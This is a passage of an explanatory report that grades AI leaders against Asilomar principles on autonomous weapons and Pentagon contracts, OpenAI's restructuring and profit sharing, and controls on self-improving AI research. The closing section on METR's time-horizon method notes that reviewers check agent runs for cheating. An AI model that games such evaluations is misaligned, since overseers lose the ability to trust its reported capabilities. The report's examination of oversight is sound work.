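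Some weapons are autonomous only if their users choose to run them that way. Suppose a commander orders 20 drones to attack the soldiers in a valley. If each drone finds a target and waits for approval, a human makes 20 decisions. If the drones select targets and attack without waiting, they are lethal autonomous weapons, and one order can lead to 20 attacks that nobody approved individually. The hardware and most of the software could be the same in both cases.

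### Two company bans

Google published its own AI principles in June 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program in which Google's software analyzed drone footage. The company promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for other technology whose main purpose was to injure people. The promise went further than principle 18 because it also ruled out weapons under full human control. It was still in place in February 2024, according to an archived copy cited in Neowin's *Google no longer promises to refrain from using AI in military weaponry*.

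Google removed it a year later. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, defended the change in a post on 4 February 2025, as Computer Weekly reported. The post, Google's *Responsible AI*, says that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that governments and international bodies had since published common standards. It also refers to a global competition for AI leadership, states that "democracies should lead", and calls on companies and governments with democratic values to create AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

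In place of the exclusion, Google now assesses whether a project's benefits "substantially outweigh" its risks. It also considers whether the work needs custom development or only generally available technology, and promises to respect widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

These are reasons for working with democratic governments, which Google could already do under the old rule so long as it avoided weapons. They don't explain why Google removed the ban on weapons, and the word "weapons" does not appear in the post. The new test is also much harder to check from outside, since only Google can weigh the benefits and risks of a secret project. International law is a weak substitute for the ban because no treaty specifically prohibits lethal autonomous weapons.

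OpenAI had dropped a broader ban the year before, when it removed a prohibition on "military and warfare" applications from its usage policies in January 2024. The Intercept noticed the change, although OpenAI still prohibited using its services to develop weapons or harm others. That December, OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, a defense company, to improve systems that protect people from drone attacks. In June 2025, it won a one-year Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million for uses such as data analysis and cybersecurity, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026).

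None of this work supplies lethal autonomous weapons. A system that shoots down an unmanned drone does not attack a person. OpenAI's change allowed military customers in general but kept the restriction closest to principle 18, whereas Google removed the same restriction.

### The drone-swarm contest

In January 2026 the Pentagon started a secret contest, with a $100 million prize, for technology that lets people direct swarms of autonomous drones by voice. Musk's SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI were among the few companies competing, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026). The report relied on unnamed sources. Singh, writing for Reuters, could not verify it, and neither the companies nor the Pentagon unit in charge immediately replied to questions.

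If the report is right, Musk has changed course. Bloomberg recalled that he had argued against making "new tools for killing people", and he signed the Future of Life Institute's 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons. A person giving a spoken order controls the swarm but, as with the drones in the valley, may not control each attack. Whether principle 18 applies depends on what the drones are allowed to do between the order and the attack. There appears to be no public account of that, or of what Musk's companies delivered.

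A company could enter the contest without accepting autonomous killing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reports that Anthropic also submitted a proposal, while it was refusing to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic presumably thought a swarm could operate within its limits.

Google also entered, and its proposal advanced. Bloomberg reported in *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) that Google told the government on 11 February it was withdrawing, after an internal ethics review. This is the best evidence of restraint by any signatory-led developer on principle 18, because Google gave up a chance of winning. It also shows that Google can still refuse weapons work without a written ban. However, its old ban would probably have ruled out the work before Google applied,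 and outsiders would have known that in advance.

### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic serves here only as a comparison, but its dispute with the Pentagon shows what can happen to a company that refuses.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its timeline from a later court opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using its AI model, Claude, for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept. It refused on 26 February.

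Amodei's objection was narrower than that of most campaigners. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day be important for national defense, but current AI models were not reliable enough to control them. A company with this view could agree to supply such weapons once its models improved, so the refusal did more to prevent unreliable weapons than to prevent an arms race.

The next day, President Trump responded by ordering federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, as O'Brien and Toropin reported in *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic technology* (2026). That label lets the government exclude a supplier over dangers such as spying or sabotage. The Pentagon canceled its contracts with Anthropic, barred other contractors from using it as a subcontractor, and ordered its staff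 to remove Claude within 180 days.

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because Hegseth had acted under two separate laws. The courts have disagreed:

- In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the designation was "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*.
- In Washington, an appeals court upheld the parallel designation on 25 September by two votes to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported the majority's view that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk.

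On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Seventeen former US officials from both parties supported the request, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*, 2026). Morse thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings in the government's favor in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

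### What OpenAI agreed to

On 27 February, the day after Anthropic's refusal, OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified systems. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) set three red lines: the military could not use OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI also opposed the designation of Anthropic and asked the Pentagon to offer every AI developer the same terms. A few days later it published extra wording against domestic surveillance, which required a separate agreement for intelligence agencies such as the NSA.

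The published contract is weaker than the red line on weapons. It lets the military use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", and bars it from using them to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Current Pentagon policy calls for appropriate human judgment over the use of force, but does not ban lethal autonomous weapons. If the policy allowed a weapon to attack without human approval, this clause would allow OpenAI's models to direct it.

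OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so the government can't loosen the contract's limits by changing those laws and policies later. But in the published wording, only the sentence about testing autonomous systems cites a dated Pentagon policy, and the sentence about human control has no date.

The technical safeguards are stronger. OpenAI provides its models only through the cloud, runs its own safety systems, and keeps security-cleared staff involved in the work. A drone that must keep fighting after an enemy jams its radio needs a model on board, and OpenAI doesn't supply one. But a cloud model could still choose targets for weapons that stay connected, so OpenAI is too confident when it writes that its models "cannot" end up powering autonomous weapons. Preventing that depends heavily on its safety systems and staff, whose work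 is classified.

### The race between governments

The race had begun before anyone signed the principles. Conn noted that the Pentagon's request for its 2017 budget, made in late 2015, included $12–15 billion for autonomous weapons and AI. According to activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), armies in a few conflicts have since used armed drones that can strike targets independently, but not yet widely.

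That leaves some time for rules, but governments have been slow to write them. On 21 November 2026, a UN conference in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on these weapons by 2028, but left open whether the rules would be binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The conference decides by consensus, so any one country could have blocked a stronger text. Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, complained that states had only agreed to talk "for the 14th year".

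The Pentagon is preparing an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone programs, which suggests that it isn't waiting for the outcome of diplomatic talks. The command's creation doesn't prove that the United States will field lethal autonomous weapons, because many of its drones could be unarmed or piloted by people.

### How far companies can prevent it

Anthropic's refusal inconvenienced the Pentagon but did not deprive it of advanced AI. Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) that, as of September, officials expected to move all classified AI work from Claude to other developers' models by October.

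One company can't stop a government that has other suppliers. If five companies can do the work and each independently has an 80% chance of refusing, the chance that all five refuse is only 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The government can lower that chance further by punishing the first company to refuse as a warning to the others.

The arms race would continue even if every frontier developer refused to take part. Toby Walsh, a signatory, told the Future of Life Institute in 2017 that militaries would start with "stupid AI" that could not distinguish combatants from civilians. A drone that attacks anything shaped like a person does not need a frontier model. Companies can therefore delay the most sophisticated weapons and make them more expensive, but only governments can rule out the simple ones.

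The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a supplier should not keep "a private veto over lawful operations", and that officials accountable to the public should set the terms of war. The objection is serious because nobody elected Amodei or Altman. But a company that states its limits before signing a contract does not have a veto, since the government can buy from someone else, as the Pentagon did.

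Tegmark supports strict limits on these weapons but thinks companies should not be the ones to set them. In response to Hegseth's ultimatum, he argued that people's safety and rights must not depend on "a company's internal policy" and asked lawmakers to write the limits into law. If they did, "any lawful use" would no longer include the uses Anthropic refused. The two sides disagree more about whether a company may refuse those uses before such a law exists than about who should decide.

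### Must democracies arm first?

The best argument for building these weapons is that an enemy may build them anyway. If one army's drones wait 30 seconds for a human to approve each attack and the other's strike at once, the slower army could lose most of its drones before they fire. According to this argument, if Russia won't accept binding rules, democracies that hold back will only give it an advantage. Google made a general version of this case for AI in its post, and OpenAI justified its agreement partly by the growing threat from adversaries putting AI into their own systems.

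The counterargument is that this reasoning leads to arms races. Russia can make the same argument about the United States, and each side's new weapons then confirm the other's fears. If both countries remove the 30-second wait, neither gains an advantage, but both have weapons that can kill the wrong people before anyone can intervene. Conn pointed out that the United States and Russia held more than 70,000 nuclear weapons at the peak of the Cold War, far more than either needed to destroy the other.

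The Future of Life Institute's 2015 letter proposed preventing an arms race by banning offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. It noted that chemists and biologists had supported successful agreements against chemical and biological weapons. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because inspectors can look for a stock of nerve gas, whereas a software update might remove a drone's need for human approval before it attacks. A government could therefore reasonably fear that its rivals would cheat.

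That fear justifies research into autonomous weapons and defenses against them, but not opposition to binding rules, because a country can prepare for a rival's cheating while it negotiates. A signatory can therefore believe that democracies should lead in military AI and still honor principle 18 by supporting a treaty. Hassabis, Altman and Musk lead companies that the US government depends on, so it would take their support for a treaty seriously, but none appears to have campaigned for binding rules before the 2026 conference.

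### Verdicts on principle 18

| Signatory | Finding | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis | Partly kept | Signed the 2018 pledge, but later defended the removal of Google's weapons exclusion |
| Shane Legg | Kept | Signed the 2018 pledge; no known weapons work under his authority |
| Mustafa Suleyman | Kept | Signed the 2018 pledge; no known weapons work under his authority |
| Sam Altman | Partly kept | Set a red line against autonomous weapons, but accepted a weaker contract |
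| Ilya Sutskever | Partly kept | No known weapons work, but no known effort to prevent the race |
| Elon Musk | Cannot be judged | His companies reportedly entered the drone-swarm contest, but the details are secret |
| Yann LeCun | Partly kept | No known weapons work under his authority, but no known effort since 2017 to prevent the race |
| Jeff Dean | Kept | No known weapons work under his authority; backed Anthropic in court |

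Sundar Pichai runs Google, so Hassabis is not responsible for every defense contract there. But Hassabis is responsible for his February 2025 post, in which he publicly supported ending a limit stricter than principle 18 required. After that post, he no longer met the strict reading of the principle, only the lenient one.

The findings for Legg and Suleyman are based on little more than their signatures on a pledge, though it did call for international law against these weapons. Dean took a greater risk by joining Google and OpenAI employees in supporting a rival against the government, which was also a customer of his employer.

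There is no public evidence that OpenAI supplies lethal autonomous weapons. The finding on Altman could still become less favorable, because OpenAI's most sensitive work is classified and the contract would permit some uses that the company's red line forbids.

Musk controls both SpaceX and xAI, so he can't attribute their bid to anyone else. He has broken the principle if they knowingly supplied technology for drones that choose and attack people without human approval, but has partly kept it if a human has to approve each attack. SpaceX and xAI could help settle this by publishing what their system allows the drones to do.

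## Sharing the benefits and profits of AI

Principle 14 (Shared Benefit) concerns how many people AI helps, and principle 15 (Shared Prosperity) concerns who receives the wealth it creates. Most people encounter the AI companies led by signatories through a free chatbot. A student in Nairobi who revises for an exam with the free version of ChatGPT benefits from AI but has no claim on the income OpenAI earns from it.

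A lenient reading of principle 14 requires a developer to offer the general public something useful that is free or cheap. A strict reading also requires the developer to give away work it could have sold, because "as many people as possible" includes people who will never be customers.

The lenient reading of principle 15 requires a definite arrangement that gives people other than a company's owners and staff a share of its income, or support for a specific tax or public fund that would do so. The strict reading also requires that share to grow with the wealth AI creates and to reach people in every country. Free services also benefit people, but if they counted under both principle 14 and principle 15, a company could satisfy both by offering a popular chatbot, without sharing its profits.

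### Who can use AI

In the spring of 2026, ChatGPT had roughly 900 million weekly users, and a little over 50 million of them paid, according to company figures in Particle.news' *Leak of OpenAI Cap Table Highlights Microsoft's Big Stake*. The rest, about 94%, used it for free. Google reported around 750 million monthly users for its Gemini app early that year. Adding the two figures would be misleading because many people use both products, and one count is weekly while the other is monthly.

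Companies offer these free services partly to find customers, and in February 2026 OpenAI began showing advertisements to some free users in the United States. Principle 14 doesn't require a developer to lose money, so OpenAI's commercial motive doesn't violate it. But that motive makes free access less dependable, since a company can cut back a service that stops paying for itself. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, free users could try it the same day, but with tight limits, and the strongest version cost $200 a month.

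AI use differs greatly between countries. Microsoft's AI Economy Institute estimated that 24.7% of working-age people in the richer countries of the "Global North" used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1% in the Global South. The gap had widened slightly from six months earlier. Microsoft sells AI and based the estimate on data from its own products, so the exact percentages may be inaccurate.

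OpenAI's researchers found a more hopeful trend in September 2025, with ChatGPT growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest. Both findings can be true. If use rises from 2% to 4% of people in a poor country and from 40% to 50% in a rich one, it grows much faster in the poor country, but the gap widens from 38 to 46 percentage points. OpenAI has tried to reach poorer users, for example by offering people in India a free year of its cheapest paid plan from November 2025. No AI company can do much alone for the 2.2 billion people who the International Telecommunication Union estimated were still offline that year.

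Google DeepMind's AlphaFold is the best example of a signatory-led developer giving away something valuable. AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. Biologists need these shapes to understand diseases and design drugs, but working out one in a laboratory can take months or years. In 2021 the company published the program's code and, with a European research institute, opened a free database of predictions, which it expanded in 2022 to more than 200 million proteins. According to Google DeepMind, over three million researchers in more than 190 countries have used AlphaFold, including a million in low- and middle-income countries.

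Anyone may use that database for free, including drug companies. Google DeepMind was less generous with AlphaFold 3, which it announced in May 2024. It withheld the code for six months and then released it only for noncommercial use. Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that Hassabis also runs, uses the technology commercially.

In August 2025, OpenAI gave away two language models that people can run and modify on their own computers without its permission. The larger one performed about as well as o4-mini, a model OpenAI was then selling. xAI has given up less, because it released the weights of Grok-1 eleven days before announcing a successor, and those of Grok 2.5 the month after it launched Grok 4.

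### Who owns OpenAI

OpenAI has changed its ownership twice since its founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit, which has no shareholders and can't pay out profits. Musk was one of its largest donors.

By 2019 OpenAI wanted billions of dollars for computing power, and investors would expect a return on that money. It therefore announced a "capped-profit" company controlled by the nonprofit (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit, and everything above the limit would go to the nonprofit. The limit was 100 times the investment for the first investors, and the company expected to set lower limits for later ones. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Sutskever co-wrote the announcement.

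OpenAI described itself as "legally and personally" committed to its mission but reserved the right to change its structure as the world changed. In December 2024 it proposed ending the nonprofit's control of the business. It dropped that plan in May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and completed a different restructuring on 28 October 2025.

According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public-benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must pursue a stated public mission and consider interests beyond those of its shareholders. OpenAI removed the profit caps, and every owner now holds ordinary shares.

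| Owner at the October 2025 conversion | Share |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% |
| Microsoft | About 27% |
| Other investors, current and former employees | 47% |

The Foundation also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. It appoints and can remove the company's directors. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported that the agreements with the attorneys general also gave the nonprofit a veto over new model releases.

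The Foundation's independence is harder to establish, because seven of its eight directors at the time of the conversion, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. Orson Aguilar, who leads a coalition of nonprofits that monitors OpenAI, asked in The Chronicle of Philanthropy whether the Foundation was a real foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". Altman held no shares in the company, according to the ownership table that leaked in spring 2026.

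By the end of 2025 the Foundation's shares and rights to shares were worth about $167 billion, making it the largest charity in the United States by assets, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It had started 2025 with about $14 million. In spring 2026 investors put $122 billion into the company at a valuation of $852 billion. If all that money bought new shares and the Foundation bought none, the Foundation's stake fell to about 22%, but its value rose to about $190 billion.

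So far the Foundation has given away very little of this. It awarded about $41 million in 2025, or 25 cents for every $1,000 of its year-end assets. Most of the money went to 208 community organizations, all in the United States, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. The Foundation had owned its shares for only two months by then, so the comparison is a little unfair. Its giving has since sped up. *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (金融界, 2026), a Chinese summary of the New York Times report, reports that the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants in the previous eight months and had already paid several hundred million of it.

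Even $1 billion is 0.6% of $167 billion. US law makes most private foundations spend about 5% of their assets each year. At that rate the OpenAI Foundation would spend more than $8 billion a year, but it has a different legal status. It has promised $25 billion, with no deadline, for curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. The Foundation can reasonably answer that its wealth is in shares, not cash, and that large holdings are harder to sell until OpenAI goes public.

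### Did the nonprofit give up too much?

Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that OpenAI's nonprofit used to own most of the company's possible future profits and accepted 26% instead. Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, presented the same deal in *Built to benefit everyone* as a direct route to major resources before AGI arrives. A simplified example shows why both descriptions are partly true.

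Suppose investors had put in $10 billion, all under a 100-fold cap. They would take the first $1 trillion of returns, and the nonprofit would take the rest. If R is the total return in trillions of dollars, the nonprofit would receive

- under the cap: R − 1, or nothing if R is below 1
- with a 26% stake: 0.26 × R

The two amounts are equal when R − 1 = 0.26R, so R = 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35.

| Total returns | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Nonprofit's share with 26% |
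|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | $0 | $0.13 trillion |
| $1 trillion | $0 | $0.26 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $0.52 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The stake is better for the nonprofit if OpenAI becomes one of the world's most valuable companies, but the cap is far better if AI transforms the economy. Suppose the $0.5 trillion outcome has a 90% chance and the $10 trillion outcome has a 10% chance. On average, the cap would be worth $0.9 trillion to the nonprofit and the stake about $0.38 trillion, even though the stake pays more nine times out of ten. Principle 15 matters most in the $10 trillion case, because a few owners could then end up with a large part of the world's income.

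The example leaves out several things, and they don't all favor the same side.

- **Different caps.** The 100-fold cap covered only the first round of investors. Microsoft was not among them, as Fortune (2019) reported. If others had added $50 billion under a tenfold cap, investors would have taken the first $1.5 trillion and the crossing point would have been about $2 trillion.
- **A rising cap.** According to press reports collected in *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, the cap was due to rise by 20% a year from 2025, though OpenAI had not acknowledged this. At that rate a 100-fold cap would pass 3,800-fold after 20 years, and the nonprofit might never have received anything.
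- **The warrant and new investors.** The warrant gives the Foundation more than 26% if the share price rises enough. Each sale of new shares gives it less.
- **Time.** The Foundation can borrow against shares or sell some of them now, whereas under the cap it would have had to wait until investors had received their full return.
- **The size of the total.** Investors might have put in much less money under the old terms, leaving a smaller company to share.

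The reports of a rising cap matter most. If they were right, the old promise was already much weaker before the conversion, and Mowshowitz's comparison counts profits the nonprofit was unlikely to receive. If they were wrong, the nonprofit gave up most of its claim on the outcome for which OpenAI's founders had designed the cap.

### Musk's lawsuit and his own company

Musk sued in 2024, alleging that Altman and Brockman had taken the $38 million he gave to a charity and used it to build a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's lawyers replied that he had attached no conditions to the gifts and that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind.

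The case reached trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. After three weeks of testimony, a nine-person advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, Michigan Public (2026) reported. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding on 18 May and dismissed the claims.

The verdict for OpenAI did not settle the dispute about its structure. The verdict form published by The Decoder (2026) shows that the jury answered questions only about the three-year time limit, not about whether Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told the Daily Journal that the evidence on that question was strong, but he has an interest in that view, and no court has yet agreed with him. Musk announced an appeal.

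Musk's own company, xAI, has done less to share its income than OpenAI, which he sued. xAI began as a public-benefit corporation, a status that gave it a formal public purpose, but had dropped that status by May 2024, as CNBC reported from state records the following year. The change came within months of Musk's first lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its public purpose. It had little direct effect on who receives xAI's profits, because a public-benefit corporation can pay all of them to its shareholders. But xAI has no equivalent of the OpenAI Foundation, and when SpaceX bought it for $250 billion in February 2026, that value belonged to xAI's investors and staff.

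### Wages and jobs

Most people receive their share of a country's prosperity as wages, so if AI were raising pay widely, fulfilling principle 15 would depend less on foundations or taxes. The evidence from 2026 on whether AI is doing this is mixed.

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million (4.5%) fewer than the 33.4 million it would have if employment had kept to its 2005–2019 trend. The calculation is by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former commerce secretary. They found that employers had stopped hiring people rather than laid them off. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was also 3% to 8% below its recent average.

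The 1.5 million figure is the difference between actual employment and what it would have been had the old trend continued, so anything that pushed employment off that trend would contribute to it. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. The timing supports their caution, because white-collar employment started to fall in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared and before many companies had reorganized their work around AI.

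Other data point the other way. Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, reported that finance and professional services, both thought vulnerable to AI, led a rise in US job openings in October. The hiring rate, however, did not change. Hale (2026), in *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect*, described a report that found AI was not the main cause of unemployment among recent graduates.

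AI may be affecting pay before it affects the number of jobs. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo Global Management, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025, using records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude to do. They measured how wage growth changed in occupations that use AI heavily and subtracted the change in the others. If growth slowed by three percentage points in the first group and one in the second, they would attribute the two-point difference to AI.

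Real wage growth fell by an estimated 6.7% after 2023 in occupations that use AI heavily, with no detectable loss of jobs. It fell by 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter of workers, while there was no significant effect on top earners. The estimated loss of income is $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. The method can't separate the effect of AI from other changes that affected the same occupations at the same time, and the end of the hiring boom is an obvious alternative explanation. But if the estimate is roughly right, employers have kept much of the gain from AI while their lowest-paid workers lost income.

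*Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey report by Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), forecasts that the economy will create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. But more than 70% of the decline in employment could be in the two lowest-paid fifths of the workforce, and about 60% of the growth in the two highest. An office clerk who loses her job would share in that growth only if she could get one of the better-paid jobs, such as hospital manager.

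This evidence weakens the assumption that prosperity will spread through the labor market on its own. It doesn't prove that a signatory broke principle 15, because Altman, Hassabis and Musk don't set wages across the economy.

### Companies or taxation?

A developer could reply, with good reason, that sharing prosperity is a task for governments. A tax applies to every company, including those whose leaders signed nothing. If only one company gives away half its profits, it has less to invest than its rivals. Voters can remove the politicians who set taxes but have no say over the OpenAI Foundation's directors. The Future of Life Institute's wording also does not specify who should share the prosperity.

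But taxes are national, and principle 15 refers to "all of humanity". A US tax on OpenAI could fund a check for every American and leave the student in Nairobi with nothing. A foundation can spend money anywhere, although the OpenAI foundation's first grants went only to Americans. Companies also influence what governments tax. A signatory who thinks taxation is the way to share AI's profits should therefore support a tax that their own company would pay.

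In a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman proposed that large companies give 2.5% of their market value to a public fund each year, in shares, and that landowners pay 2.5% of the value of their land. The fund would distribute the money and shares to every adult citizen. At its spring 2026 valuation of $852 billion, OpenAI would owe about $21 billion a year, or roughly $80 for each American adult. The payments would be large only because many other companies and landowners would also contribute.

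He also helped pay for one of the largest American trials of a basic income, a regular payment with no conditions. Researchers gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and compared them with 2,000 who received $50 a month. In results published in 2024, the first group spent more on basic needs and on helping others, and worked about 1.3 hours a week less. In April 2026 OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund that would give citizens a stake in the growth of AI.

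OpenAI's lobbying on tax has been less generous. In October 2025 it asked the White House to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers, servers and parts of the power grid. This request is compatible with taxing large companies in the future, but it was detailed and would have helped OpenAI at once, whereas the wealth fund was one idea in a discussion paper. AI companies' political spending has likewise focused on how governments regulate AI rather than how they share its proceeds.

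A month after the Asilomar conference, Musk told an audience in Dubai that some kind of universal basic income would be necessary, and he now predicts a "universal high income". He has not identified a tax that would pay for it, and in 2021 he attacked a proposal to tax billionaires' unrealized gains. Suleyman argued in his 2023 book, *The Coming Wave*, for shifting taxes from labor towards capital, which would raise taxes on companies such as Microsoft. In interviews, Hassabis has discussed the need to distribute AI's gains, but he has not proposed anything as specific.

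Some economists would rather not rely on payments at all. Irwin and Brown reported that Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, wants governments to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services. He thinks a shortage of workers, unlike a monthly check, gives people the power to demand better pay. His plan would still depend on the same willingness to be taxed.

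### Verdicts on principles 14 and 15

| Signatory | Access (14) | Ownership (15) |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Kept | Partly kept |
| Demis Hassabis | Kept | Cannot be judged |
| Elon Musk | Partly kept | Broken |

Altman and Hassabis meet the strict reading on access because, besides running free services, their companies gave away work they could have sold. The large gap in access between countries results mostly from poverty and poor internet connections, which neither of them controls. Musk meets the lenient reading, since anyone can use a basic version of Grok for free, but xAI has given away little that is valuable to its business.

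On ownership, Altman gets credit for the Foundation's stake and for proposing a specific tax. He falls short of the strict reading because the conversion removed the nonprofit's claim on the largest possible profits, and almost none of the Foundation's wealth has reached anyone yet, especially outside the United States. Hassabis can't be judged because Google's parent company, Alphabet, decides what happens to the profits from his work.

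Unlike Hassabis, Musk had the authority to share his AI company's income. He has set up no arrangement to share xAI's income and has supported no specific tax or fund, so he fails even the lenient reading. In 2012 he promised to give most of his fortune to charity, but that was five years before he signed the principles, and the promise sets no date. xAI's heavy spending and low earnings don't excuse him, because OpenAI was also losing money when its Foundation received 26% of the company.

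## Controls on AI that improves itself

Under principle 22, AI systems that could rapidly improve or copy themselves "must be subject to strict safety and control measures". No such systems existed in 2017. By 2026 OpenAI had a plan to automate AI research by a set date, so signatories could no longer treat the principle as hypothetical.

A signatory breaks this principle only if the developer is designing systems to improve themselves or their successors, those systems could produce rapid gains, and the controls on them are not strict.

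### Automating AI research

In October 2025 Altman said it was plausible that OpenAI would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (Ammon News, 2026) reports that he called these goals the "core thrust" of the company's research program. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met the first target. It defined the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The full researcher would set its own questions and need less supervision.

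OpenAI chose the target, wrote the definition and judged the result itself. It published some figures, which Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*. By mid-August, its AI agents were contributing 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday of human labor. The median researcher was spending more than $600 a day on computing for agents, and the heaviest users more than $7,000. Kahn described the 3.1 workdays as three days of research output, but OpenAI called them "effort", and an agent that spends a day on a useless experiment adds as much effort as one that makes a discovery. The announcement is still believable, because the definition is modest and outside tests also show that AI can complete software tasks lasting more than a day.

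A narrower example is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. It uses Gemini models to propose changes to a computer program, and an automatic test scores each new version. The best versions become the starting points for the next round. AlphaEvolve found a faster way to do one of the calculations used to train Gemini. Gemini had therefore helped to speed up Gemini's training, but the training time fell by only 1%. The method also works only where a computer can score the result.

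Developers often cite the share of their code that AI writes, but this is a poor guide to how much faster the work goes. In October 2024 Sundar Pichai put the share at more than a quarter of Google's new code, and a year later Dario Amodei put it at about 90% for much of Anthropic. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading developers. *Progress Report* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, notes that the models of early 2025 slowed down experienced open-source programmers in a controlled trial, when AI was already writing a large part of Google's code. Newer models appear to speed programmers up, but METR can no longer measure the effect well with such trials, partly because some programmers refuse to do certain tasks without AI.

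Principle 22 covers systems designed for recursive self-improvement, and an automated researcher that improves the next model is what most people mean by that term. OpenAI's published targets are enough to bring it under the principle. A developer might object that people still direct the research and that the AI works on its successor rather than on itself, and OpenAI stresses that humans remain in charge. But if the principle applied only once no human took part, it would be too late to add the controls. Google DeepMind qualifies less clearly, because AlphaEvolve is a general tool for improving algorithms, though Google has used it on its own AI.

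### How METR measures the pace

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of the tasks a model can complete with a given reliability. Length here means the time a skilled person needs, which is usually much longer than the time the AI takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method.

1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours.
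2. An AI agent attempts each task six times. Reviewers check the results for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task.

The curve has the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is two hours and b is 1. The model then has a 50% chance at a two-hour task, an 80% chance at a half-hour task and a 20% chance at an eight-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is only a quarter of its 50% one, so a headline figure at 50% describes work that the model often gets wrong.

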